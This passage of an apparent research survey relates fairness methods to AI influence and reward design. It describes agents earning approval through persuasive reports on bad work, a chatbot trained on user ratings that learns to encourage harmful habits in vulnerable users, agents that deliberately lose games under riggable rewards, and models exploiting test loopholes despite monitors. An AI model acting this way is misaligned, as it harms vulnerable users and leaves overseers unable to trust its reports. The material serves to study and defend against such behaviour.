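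Without such experiments the company needs an assumption that the data can't supply. It might know, for instance, that knowledge has no effect on purchases except through rankings. It might also require the predictor to attribute as much as possible to the protected variable, which selects A by decree. That would be the cautious choice, though if B happened to be true the system would give worse matches than it could. (These remedies are inferences from the structure of the example.)

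The two lenders with identical statistics posed the same difficulty. Unlike the lenders' auditor, the game company can run experiments, if it can afford them and they do no harm.

### Locking the reward record

Suppose that an agent's reward comes from a human overseer who reads its reports and approves or rejects the work. The approvals go into a log, and training uses the log. To prevent tampering, the engineers lock the log so that the agent can't write to it. That blocks one route, but a longer one remains:

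action → report → overseer's belief about the work → approval → log → reward.

The engineers can't cut the route through the overseer's beliefs, because without it the reward would carry no information about the work. The graphical test from the opening section then allows an instrumental control incentive on every variable along that route, including those beliefs. An agent that writes a persuasive report about bad work can earn approval without touching the log, and an audit would find every entry genuine. Locking the log is like deleting the sex column from a hiring file, because the variable that mattered is still present in other forms. This comparison is an inference, whereas the incentive follows from a proved criterion.

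The engineers might go further and protect something in the overseer's head. Say they choose the overseer's trust in the agent, and score each action by the approval it would get if trust stayed at its original level. The agent sometimes gives the overseer a long, friendly explanation of its methods. Each explanation makes the overseer more familiar with the methods, which is desirable, and also more trusting, which isn't. If the two always rise together, the training data fit a predictor on which trust earns the approvals and equally one on which familiarity does. Under the second, the agent keeps giving explanations that inflate trust, and the protection has no effect. (This is the game example with the names changed, and it is an inference, not an experimental result.)

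An agent that can write messages and choose what to show people can also create new correlates of the overseer's trust while it works. A search through all the parts of a fixed model, like the one by Yeom and colleagues, would miss these new correlates.

The engineers could run a version of the tutorial experiment in the overseer's case. For a random share of the tasks, one overseer would judge the work without seeing the agent's explanation, and another would judge the same work after reading it. If approval is much higher with the explanation, the engineers still have to find out whether it helped the overseer understand the work or only made the work look better. For that they need some tasks where they already know how good the work is.

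## Can an agent exert influence while its average effect is zero?

The engineers' experiment compares average approval with and without the agent's explanation. Suppose the explanation makes half of the overseers more trusting and the other half less trusting by the same amount. Average approval doesn't change, so the engineers conclude that the explanation has no effect, although it changed every overseer's opinion. Fairness research had this problem early on, because demographic parity also compares averages.

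### Equal rates and unfair treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe three ways to treat a protected group badly while satisfying parity exactly.

One example is called reduced utility. In one culture the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population it is the other way round. An employer unaware of this difference recruits finance graduates from both groups at the same rate. This satisfies parity, but because the employer ignored group membership, it hired the weaker members of the first group.

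An employer can deliberately create a self-fulfilling prophecy by picking unqualified members of the protected group and later citing their poor results as a reason to stop hiring from it. Carelessness can have much the same effect. Some firms reportedly make sure they interview enough minority candidates, because auditors check the number, but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

In subset targeting, equal treatment of a whole group hides unequal treatment within it. Suppose that 100 people are HIV-positive, that 20 of them have AIDS, and that an advertiser must reach HIV-positive and HIV-negative people at the same rate. The advertiser shows its advertisement to all 20 people with AIDS, to none of the other 80, and to a random 20% of HIV-negative people. Both rates are 20%, yet everyone with AIDS is in the audience. An advertiser that wanted to avoid people with AIDS could now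 refuse to deal with anyone in that audience, at the price of a fifth of its HIV-negative customers. (The numbers are illustrative, but the scheme is from Dwork and colleagues.)

Subset targeting carries over to agents most directly. A recommender that pushes half of its readers to the left and the other half equally far to the right leaves the average opinion unchanged. (This is an inference from the definition.)

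Dwork and colleagues propose a constraint on pairs of individuals instead:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) is the probability distribution over treatments that person x faces, D measures how far apart two such distributions are, and d measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. Similar people must then face similar distributions over treatments, whatever groups they belong to. Somebody has to supply d, which the researchers count among the hardest parts of their proposal.

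### Groups that nobody listed

A less demanding option keeps the comparison of rates but applies it to many more groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) starts from a classifier that accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects every black woman and every white man. If the four combinations are equally common, it accepts 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of black people and 50% of white people.

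Their measure of unfairness to a group g is

(share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate|.

This is 0.5 × 0 = 0 for men as a whole and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for black women. Subgroup fairness requires the measure to stay below a chosen limit γ for every group in some large class, such as all combinations of the listed attributes. The class can't include every possible group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it gets wrong.

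Checking these groups one by one soon becomes impossible, since their number grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a mistreated group is essentially the same problem as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes slightly better than chance. For instance, if the classifier accepts half of all people, a group with unfairness γ gives a predictor that is right at least ½ + γ of the time. This prediction problem is hard in the worst case, even for simple classes of groups, but ordinary learning methods often solve it well enough on real data.

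The problem also arises without anyone designing it. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained models on four datasets to equalize false positive rates, first for single attributes and then for a rich class of subgroups. On three of the four, the single-attribute models did much worse on subgroups than the models trained for subgroups directly. One dataset covers violent crime in American communities and has 18 race-related protected attributes. A model trained on it for accuracy alone had an unfairness of 0.026, which could mean that a tenth of the communities had a false positive rate 26 percentage points off the average. Subgroup training cut the unfairness below 0.005 but raised the error from 12% to 16%. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports the same pattern for several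 common fairness methods, which often satisfy the constraint on each attribute but violate it on intersections of attributes.

### Two users in a hundred

The measure multiplies by group size because nobody can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups. When applied to influence on people, it can therefore largely miss strong influence on a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users tell a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use. Vulnerable users give good ratings when the chatbot encourages them to give in, while the others prefer sound advice.

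Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful habits and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Across the experiments, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter the training conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

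Suppose such a chatbot gave harmful encouragement to every vulnerable user and to nobody else. The unfairness to vulnerable users would be 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, which is less than the crime model's unfairness before any correction, and a limit of 0.02 would permit it. This calculation applies the fairness measure to a case its inventors did not consider. The chatbot's average effect is small because few people are affected, whereas the recommender's is zero because opposite effects cancel. Cancellation is harder to detect, and in some cases the agent can benefit from it.

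### A child who asks for career advice

Those cases involve agents that learn what to reward while they act. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that such a learning process should have. In its example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. If the parent answers "banker", the child's reward function becomes R_B, which gives a reward of 10. If the parent answers "doctor", the reward function becomes R_D, which gives a reward of only 1, because banking is easier to do well in.

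A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change the expected reward function by its choice of policy. For every history h so far and any two policies π and π′,

E[R | h, π] = E[R | h, π′].

The expectation here is an average of reward functions. An even chance of R_B and R_D, for example, has the expectation ½R_B + ½R_D.

The other property is the uninfluenceability mentioned earlier, where only facts about the environment decide the reward function. Formally, some fixed rule P(R | μ) assigns reward functions to environments μ, and after a complete history h the process gives

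P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all the environments that the agent considers possible. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whether the child's process has either property depends on what the child believes about the parents.

- The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. The process is uninfluenceable, because there is a fact about which career the parents favour, and asking either of them reveals it.
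- Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The process is unriggable, since asking either parent gives an even chance of each career. But it isn't uninfluenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the first answer requires the fact to be "banker" and the second requires it to be "doctor".
- The mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, and the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

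A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point from becoming a doctor. Yet not asking her would give a banker 10 points instead of 9, and a doctor 1 instead of 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, meaning that no other policy is certain to do better on every reward function being considered. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads to such a sacrifice.

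### Playing chess to lose

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss before a chess game decides which colour an agent plays and how it is rewarded. On heads, the agent plays white and gets 1 point if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets the point if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may invert the reward rule, so that it gets the point for a black victory on heads and a white victory on tails. It still plays white on heads and black on tails.

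| | Heads: agent plays white | Tails: agent plays black | Chance that white is the rewarded side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule left alone | White's victory rewarded | Black's victory rewarded | 50% |
| Rule inverted | Black's victory rewarded | White's victory rewarded | 50% |

The expected reward function is the same in both rows, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent inverts the rule, it gets its reward whenever its opponent wins. Against an equally good opponent, it might win half its games, but it can lose nearly all of them on purpose. The best policy is therefore to invert the rule and then play badly.

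The average doesn't show this because it leaves out which side the agent plays. The average of the two reward functions is ½ for every possible game, so an agent with that fixed reward wouldn't care who won. The actual agent cares whether the colour it plays matches the colour that earns the reward, and its action completely reverses this match.

### The same effect in one bit

Let A be 1 if the agent inverts the rule and 0 if not, let C be the result of the fair coin, and let B record which side's victory is rewarded. Then B is the exclusive-or of A and C, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

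B = A ⊕ C.

For either value of A, B is 1 half of the time. The mutual information between A and B is therefore zero, and a penalty on it, such as Cundy and Ermon's, charges nothing. Once the coin is known, the action determines B completely. If the agent inverts half of the time at random, the mutual information given the coin is

I(A; B | C) = 1 bit,

the most that a yes-or-no variable can carry. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use the same exclusive-or to reject the average causal effect as a measure of causal strength. The influence is there for each fixed value of the coin and vanishes in the average over both.

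However, conditioning on the coin isn't enough by itself. Like the recommender that shows every reader the same inflammatory piece, an agent that always inverts never varies its actions, so mutual information can't measure its influence.

| Agent's policy | I(A; B) | I(A; B given C) | How often B differs from its value under no inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never invert | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Invert at random, half of the time | 0 | 1 bit | Half of the time |
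| Always invert | 0 | 0 | Always |
| See the coin first and invert on heads | 0 | 0 | Half of the time |

The entries follow from the definitions. The chess agent's best policy is in the third row, where both information measures are zero and influence is greatest.

The last row is a case that Janzing and colleagues warn about. When the action copies another cause, conditioning on that cause leaves no variation in the action, so conditional mutual information misses the effect. They propose cutting the arrow from A to B, feeding B random draws from the agent's usual actions, and measuring how much B's behaviour changes. This gives 1 bit in the last row but zero for the agent that always inverts, because its usual actions are all the same. Detecting this agent's influence requires a comparison with an action outside its policy, such as leaving the rule alone. An influence penalty makes that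 comparison through its baseline.

The baseline has to use the same coin, though. Suppose the designer simulates one game with the agent's action and another without it, and charges 1 whenever the rewarded side differs. If each simulation tosses its own coin, the two results differ half of the time whether or not the agent inverts. The expected penalty is ½ for both actions and doesn't discourage either. If both simulations share one toss, the agent pays 1 for inverting and 0 for leaving the rule alone. (This is an inference from the example, and nobody appears to have tested it on a trained agent.)

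### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The construction may need a larger set of possible environments, but the probabilities of observations stay the same.

For the child whose parents answer independently, the construction keeps the four possible pairs of answers but assigns them strange rewards. If both parents would say "banker", the reward function is (3/2)R_B − ½R_D. If both would say "doctor", it is (3/2)R_D − ½R_B, and if they would disagree, it is ½R_B + ½R_D. Now suppose that the child asks the mother and hears "banker". The father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward function is

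½[(3/2)R_B − ½R_D] + ½[½R_B + ½R_D] = R_B,

exactly as in the original process.

Equal expectations lead to equal optimal behaviour, as the researchers point out, and for the chess agent this is bad news. Its process has an uninfluenceable counterpart too, and the best policy under that counterpart is still to invert the rule and lose. The theorem thus shows that one can redescribe the manipulation as learning about an odd set of facts. It doesn't remove the manipulation. A designer who wants a guarantee has to check that the facts are the intended ones, and no parent meant to recommend one and a half times banking minus half of medicine. (The application to chess is an inference from the theorem.)

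### What would the envelope have said?

The proposed remedy is to define the reward by a counterfactual. Suppose an agent is told to maximize whatever reward someone writes down and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward that someone would have put in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note achieves nothing, because the note is not evidence of what would have happened without the agent. This is the counterfactual reward described earlier, and it makes any learning process uninfluenceable once the designer chooses a default policy.

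Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld version of the career example. Money lies one square north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square away and the mother two. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gets an even mixture of both reward functions. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, so the correct career is the one she would name.

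| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reward | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (riggable) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (riggable) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers (unriggable but influenceable) | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, unknown which (uninfluenceable) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

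In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still goes to ask her, because only an actual answer changes its reward. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because asking would replace its half-share in banking with the less rewarding career of a doctor. In the third, the unriggable agent asks the father because he is closer, and half the time he contradicts the mother.

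In the column of correct rewards, the mother's answer is true by stipulation, which favours the agent built around her answer. If the designers had chosen the father as the default, the standard agent would have received full marks in the third row. The experiment still shows that an agent can lose more than half of its real value under a process that passes the averaging test.

The counterfactual also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues caution that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want the stronger property must therefore decide many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

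### What a penalty has to hold fixed

To charge for influence that averages out, a penalty must compare the agent's action with the baseline while it holds the other causes of the protected variable fixed. For the therapy chatbot, these causes include the traits that make a user easy to manipulate. For a classifier, they include combinations of attributes that nobody listed. In the chess example, the missing cause is a coin that lands after the agent has acted. It is therefore not enough to condition on everything the agent knew at the time. (This requirement is an inference from the examples.)

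A simulator can reuse the same coin, but an experiment on real people can show each person only one of two news feeds. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what such an experiment can still establish. Suppose half of a site's readers would support some policy under the old feed, and half would support it under the new one. The new feed may have changed nobody's mind, or it may have turned every supporter into an opponent and every opponent into a supporter. If each reader's opinions under the two feeds were independent, a quarter of readers would have stopped supporting the policy and another quarter would have started. The experiment produces the same data in all three cases.

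Let p₀(X) be the chance that a reader with observed characteristics X supports the policy under the old feed, and p₁(X) the chance under the new one. By Kallus's theorem, the share of readers whom the new feed turns from supporters into opponents lies between

E[max(p₀(X) − p₁(X), 0)] and E[min(p₀(X), 1 − p₁(X))],

and no tighter limits are possible without further assumptions. If the site knows nothing about its readers, the range is 0 to 50%.

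Now suppose the site can divide its readers by age. Support falls from 90% to 10% among the younger half and rises from 10% to 90% among the older half. The range narrows to 40–50%. Since the average hasn't moved, just as many readers changed in the other direction, so the feed has changed the opinions of at least 80% of readers. If the site had recorded only a characteristic unrelated to the change, such as phone type, the range would still be 0–50%.

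Kallus also proves that an experiment gives an exact answer if and only if, for every kind of reader the data distinguish, the result is certain under at least one of the two feeds. The chess example meets this condition once the coin is on record, but people's opinions rarely will. The upper limit may overstate the true share, since *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) shows that the share reaches the limits only under extreme conditions. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) extends the analysis to harm through particular causal paths, where averages within observed subgroups again don't reveal how many individuals an intervention hurts.

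The agent may also have better information than its designer. A chatbot can pick up signs of dependence in a user's phrasing that the company's logs have no column for, and a company that deletes sensitive attributes to protect privacy can't condition on them later. Running the experiment on more users then makes the estimates of the two limits more precise but doesn't bring the limits closer together.

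## What happens when a model is trained against a learned measure of dependence?

Two groups' loan approval rates can be compared by counting. Measuring how strongly a language model's internal state depends on the race of the person who wrote the text is much harder, because that state is a list of hundreds of numbers and race may show only in some combination of them. A designer who wants to penalize this dependence has to estimate it, often with a second model. Training then pushes the first model towards whatever makes the estimate small.

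The estimate can be low while the true dependence is still high, which is a failure of the estimator that better measurement can fix. The harm can also remain after the dependence is gone, because independence was the wrong criterion. The agent that loses at chess on purpose is an example of this second failure, since even a perfect estimate of mutual information would not detect its influence.

### Removing an attribute with an adversary

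Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested a popular estimator, the adversary network. In one of their tasks, a model reads a tweet and predicts whether its author used a happy or an unhappy emoji. The attribute to hide is the author's race, which the dataset infers from location and wording. Training goes as follows:

1. An encoder h turns the tweet x into a list of numbers, h(x).
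2. A classifier c predicts the emoji type y from h(x).
3. An adversary tries to predict the race z from the same numbers, and each update improves its guesses.
4. The encoder's update makes the classifier's predictions better and the adversary's worse.

If L is the usual loss for wrong predictions (cross-entropy), the adversary minimizes L(adv(h(x)), z), while the encoder and classifier minimize

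L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(adv(h(x)), z).

The weight λ plays the same role as in an influence penalty. If h(x) contained no information about race, the predictions would be independent of race, because they are computed from h(x) alone.

The difficulty is that the adversary gives only a lower bound on the dependence. For any adversary,

H(z) − E[L(adv(h(x)), z)] ≤ I(h(x); z),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about race before anyone looks at h(x) and I is mutual information. The encoder's training pushes the left side down. It can do so by discarding information about race, or by keeping the information in a form that this particular adversary can't use. (The inequality is a standard property of cross-entropy.)

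Elazar and Goldberg therefore froze the encoder after training and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture and on the same tweets, to predict race. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%, while the new classifier's was 56.0%. The pattern held for other tasks and attributes, with the adversary close to chance each time.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
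|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji type | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Same | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Same | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some information, but very little about gender and age. On race in the emoji task, the fresh classifier did even better on tweets that neither model had seen, scoring 59.7%.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to stop the leak by strengthening the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised λ, and used several adversaries at once. No setting worked best in every case, and none stopped the leak. For race in the emoji task, five adversaries reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries, or with a λ of 5, the model could no longer learn the main task.

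These were small networks by today's standards, and a classifier that is right 56% of the time is not much of a threat to any one author. What carries over is the test. The number that training has been pushing down is poor evidence about the dependence that remains, and a fresh estimator is better evidence. For an influence penalty, the counterpart would be to fit a new model of users' opinions once training is over, on data from the new policy, and to measure influence with that. This is harder than in fairness, because the new model needs experiments on users and not just a column of labels. (The transfer is an inference.)

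### What later erasure methods guarantee

Some later methods replace the contest with a formula. *LEACE* (2023) finds the smallest change to a representation that leaves it uncorrelated with the attribute. When the attribute Z of each example is known, the edited representation is

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]),

where the Σ's are covariances and the plus sign marks a generalized inverse. For two groups this amounts to shifting each group so that its average lands on the overall average. The more common version of the method needs the attribute only while someone fits it.

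He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this prevents any linear predictor of the attribute from beating a constant guess on the data used for fitting. An auditor who trains a linear probe on that data will therefore find nothing, whatever has happened elsewhere. On new data, the groups' averages can still differ, and the square of that difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

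The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. Suppose a representation is a single number that is 0 for every woman and −1 or 1, with equal probability, for every man. Both groups average 0, so *LEACE* would change nothing, but squaring the number reveals each person's sex.

Kernel statistics can detect such patterns. The most common is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain as a search for pairs of functions. One function transforms the representation and the other transforms the attribute, and HSIC adds up the squared covariances that such pairs can achieve. In the example, squaring is one function that gives the game away. With n examples the estimate is

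HSIC ≈ (1/n²) · trace(K H L H).

K lists how similar each pair of representations is, L lists how similar each pair of attribute values is, and H subtracts averages. Roughly, the estimate is large when people with similar representations also tend to have similar attribute values.

For a suitable choice of similarity measure (a "characteristic kernel"), the true HSIC is zero if and only if the two variables are independent, which is more than an adversary can offer. But the search has to favour smooth functions, since with finite data some sufficiently jagged function will always find a pattern in noise. Akbari and colleagues accordingly assume that any real dependence is smooth. A dependence that alternates too finely for the chosen kernel would add little to the estimate, and a penalty on the estimate would hardly discourage it. (The last step is an inference.)

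Using a kernel in the method isn't enough either. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) removed gender well enough that predictors using the same kernel as the eraser couldn't recover it, but other nonlinear predictors could. Akbari and colleagues point out that such methods erase linearly in a transformed space, so they protect only against linear predictors in that space. Their method instead minimizes the HSIC of the finished representation.

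Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, come closest to a full guarantee. They train an encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds the original input from the erased representation and the attribute, minimizing reconstruction error plus a weighted HSIC penalty. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the independence exact, no predictor of any kind can recover the attribute from the erased representation, and no other information is lost. They note that this describes an ideal solution, not what a finite training run will find. The theorem also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is unlikely to hold in lending or hiring data, where useful features can also be proxies for the attribute. When they gradually relaxed this assumption in a simulation, small departures did only a little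 damage.

### When the estimate is right and the requirement is wrong

He and colleagues also report a result that better estimation would not change. In their example, a hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung, but it wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, since a tube reveals past treatment. Doctors use tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two often occur together. In the 19,237 images they used, about 88% of those with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

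A score that gives 1 to every collapsed lung and 0 to every other image averages 0.88 among patients with tubes and 0.11 among the rest. Linear erasure requires these averages to be equal. Lowering the score by 0.77 for everyone with a tube can achieve this while keeping the score useful, but then, among patients with the same diagnosis, the score reveals who has a tube. These numbers illustrate a general formula from He and colleagues, who prove that the conflict is unavoidable whenever task and attribute are associated. Linear erasure over the whole population must then either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly detectable among people with the same diagnosis. A similar conflict holds for exact independence.

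In the X-ray data, after erasure with *LEACE*, an attacker who saw only the representations did worse at finding tubes than one who saw only the diagnosis, so a standard audit would pass the release. But tubes were still detectable within each diagnosis. He and colleagues change the requirement instead of the estimator. Their variant removes the differences within each diagnosis but allows the association that the diagnosis itself reveals. It recovered most of the accuracy lost with *LEACE*.

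### Fairness constraints on reward models

Constraints like these fit naturally into language-model training. Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, then train the language model (the policy) to produce answers that score well. If the reward model is biased, the policy will probably learn the bias.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, constrain the reward model directly. For a prompt x with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the reward model r implies a probability of siding with the annotators:

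p = σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)),

where σ is the logistic function. Their version of demographic parity requires the average of p to be nearly the same in every group, where a group may describe the user or a person mentioned in the prompt. What the method makes independent of group is therefore the reward model's agreement with annotators, and only on average. A variant they call counterfactual fairness compares groups within levels of a permitted attribute, such as age, and involves no intervention in the causal sense.

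Averages of this kind don't require an adversary. Choi and colleagues bound the remaining violation by an optimization error plus a term that shrinks as the smallest group in the data grows. They tested the method on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. On questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, the parity constraint reduced Gemma-2-2B's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. For two other small models, the bias score fell from about 12 to 9. In these tests, the reward model chose among the given answers. In another test, the reward model reranked ten samples from the unmodified language model, and the chosen samples were less toxic. Neither kind of test shows how a policy trained on the reward would behave.

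The paper has a theorem that a policy trained on the constrained reward is no less fair than one trained on an unconstrained reward, up to a small slack. The proof starts from the fact that larger gaps in reward produce larger gaps in the policy's probabilities, but it doesn't follow that a smaller disparity between groups in the reward must produce a smaller disparity in the policy, as the proof concludes. Suppose there are two prompts about men and two about women, each with two possible answers that the original language model is equally likely to give. Let β, the strength of the pull towards the original model, be 0.1.

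| Reward model | p on men's prompts | p on women's prompts | How often the trained policy gives the annotators' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies parity | 70%, 70% | 95%, 45% | Men 100%, women 56% |
| Violates parity | 70%, 70% | 80%, 80% | Men 100%, women 100% |

Training amplifies small preferences. The 45% in the first row is a slight lean towards the wrong answer, and the policy turns it into a habit. Averages that match before this amplification need not match after it. (The example is worked out from the paper's formulas. It breaks a step of the proof, but doesn't show that such reward models are common in practice.)

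*Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* (2025) proposes a stronger condition, that the reward score should carry as little mutual information as possible about sensitive categories. It enforces this with adversarial training, so the natural check would be whether a fresh classifier can predict the categories from the score. Unlike Choi and colleagues' paper, it reports results after policy training, when disparities on a standard preference dataset were smaller. This is evidence, though not a guarantee, that some of the benefit can carry over to the policy.

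A perfect estimator wouldn't supply one. Suppose annotators prefer detailed answers when a man asks and brief, soothing ones when a woman asks, and that half the answers in the data are detailed whoever asks. A reward model that copies these preferences gives high scores to half the answers in each group. Its scores are exactly independent of sex, and it agrees with annotators equally often for men and women, so it meets both the parity constraint and the mutual-information condition. A policy trained on it gives men details and women comfort. The rewards are still independent of sex afterwards, because everyone now gets a high-scoring answer. What the designers presumably wanted was for the content of the answer not to depend on sex, and neither constraint says so. (This too is an inference from the definitions.)

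### Reward models with a bottleneck

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model that first compresses each answer into a small internal code. Training maximizes the information the code carries about which answer people preferred and minimizes the information it carries about the answer itself. This should remove irrelevant features, such as length, from the code, even though the method names no protected attribute.

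The estimator here errs on the safer side. Methods of this family, called variational information bottlenecks, replace the quantity they want to reduce with an upper bound on it. If the bound is small the true value is small as well, which is the reverse of the situation with an adversary. The criterion has an obvious gap, though. If annotators tend to favour long answers, length does predict their preferences, so the bottleneck has reason to keep it, and the same goes for a protected attribute that sways annotators. (This is an inference from the objective.)

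Miao and colleagues penalize the policy directly during its training. The penalty depends on how far each answer's code lies from the codes of the model's earlier answers, relative to how widely those are spread. They justify it empirically, having found that across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers in this space. The share of outliers also serves as a warning for stopping a run early. However, the penalty can't distinguish a good but unusual answer from one that exploits the reward model.

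### Penalties from monitors

Developers can also penalize whatever a monitor flags, without measuring dependence. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared ways of doing this. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, it could collect the reward for passing the tests without solving the problem. In the medical task, it could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. In the biography task, it could raise its score by inventing facts. The monitors were probes (small classifiers that read the model's internal activations) and judges (larger language models that read its answers).

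In the coding task, the model still exploited the loophole in most runs with a simple penalty from either kind of monitor. The monitors became less reliable during training, so their accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they would work. Four judges were about equally accurate before training, but the trained model solved 19.4% of problems with the most capable judge and 12.7% with the standard one.

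For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, or better. With the 90% monitor, the incentive is easy to work out. An answer earns 0.5 for code that runs and 3 more for passing the tests, and the penalty is 3. Exploiting the loophole is then worth

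3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and draws a false alarm 10% of the time, so it is worth

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

This is the ice-cream example with a detection rate added. It also suggests that easier problems helped because a higher success rate raises the expected reward for honest attempts. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended up exploiting the loophole, compared with 60% on the easy ones.

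The penalty weight had a narrow useful range, as it often does for influence penalties. Light penalties had no effect. With a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, doubling the weight made 40% of runs collapse into almost entirely wrong answers. In the coding task, dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them didn't stop the exploitation either.

Combining the better choices worked well in some cases. With a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems, the medical model became no more sycophantic than one trained without the loophole, and the share of exploitative biographies fell by 86 percentage points. The best probe reduced that share by only 9 points. Wong and colleagues still conclude that no method fully prevented the exploitation without reducing performance, and they tested only one small model.

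### Penalties rewritten during training

Overman and Bayati's method adjusts the weight of a penalty as the agent acts. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the weight fixed and change what the penalty covers. The reward at step t is

reward model's score − λ · (number of current penalties that apply to the answer).

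Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, looking for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, written in plain words. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list. Each penalty stays on the list until no sampled answer triggers it.

They tried this on counselling replies and short stories, using outside benchmarks as a stand-in for real quality.

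| Late in training | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling: reward model's score | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counselling: outside benchmark | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories: reward model's score | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Stories: outside benchmark | 56.0 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Stopping training at the best point would have helped, but not enough, since the unpenalized runs peaked at 3.69 and 58.9. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits didn't prevent new exploitation.

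A list that grows during training suits an agent that keeps finding new routes, which a list of proxies drawn up in advance does not. Like the rule-based penalties described earlier, though, it covers only faults that a judge can see in the text. (The comparison is an inference.)

### What common regularizers can't certify

Many training runs use no monitor, only a general restraint on how the policy may change. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask what such restraints can guarantee when the reward comes from an automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

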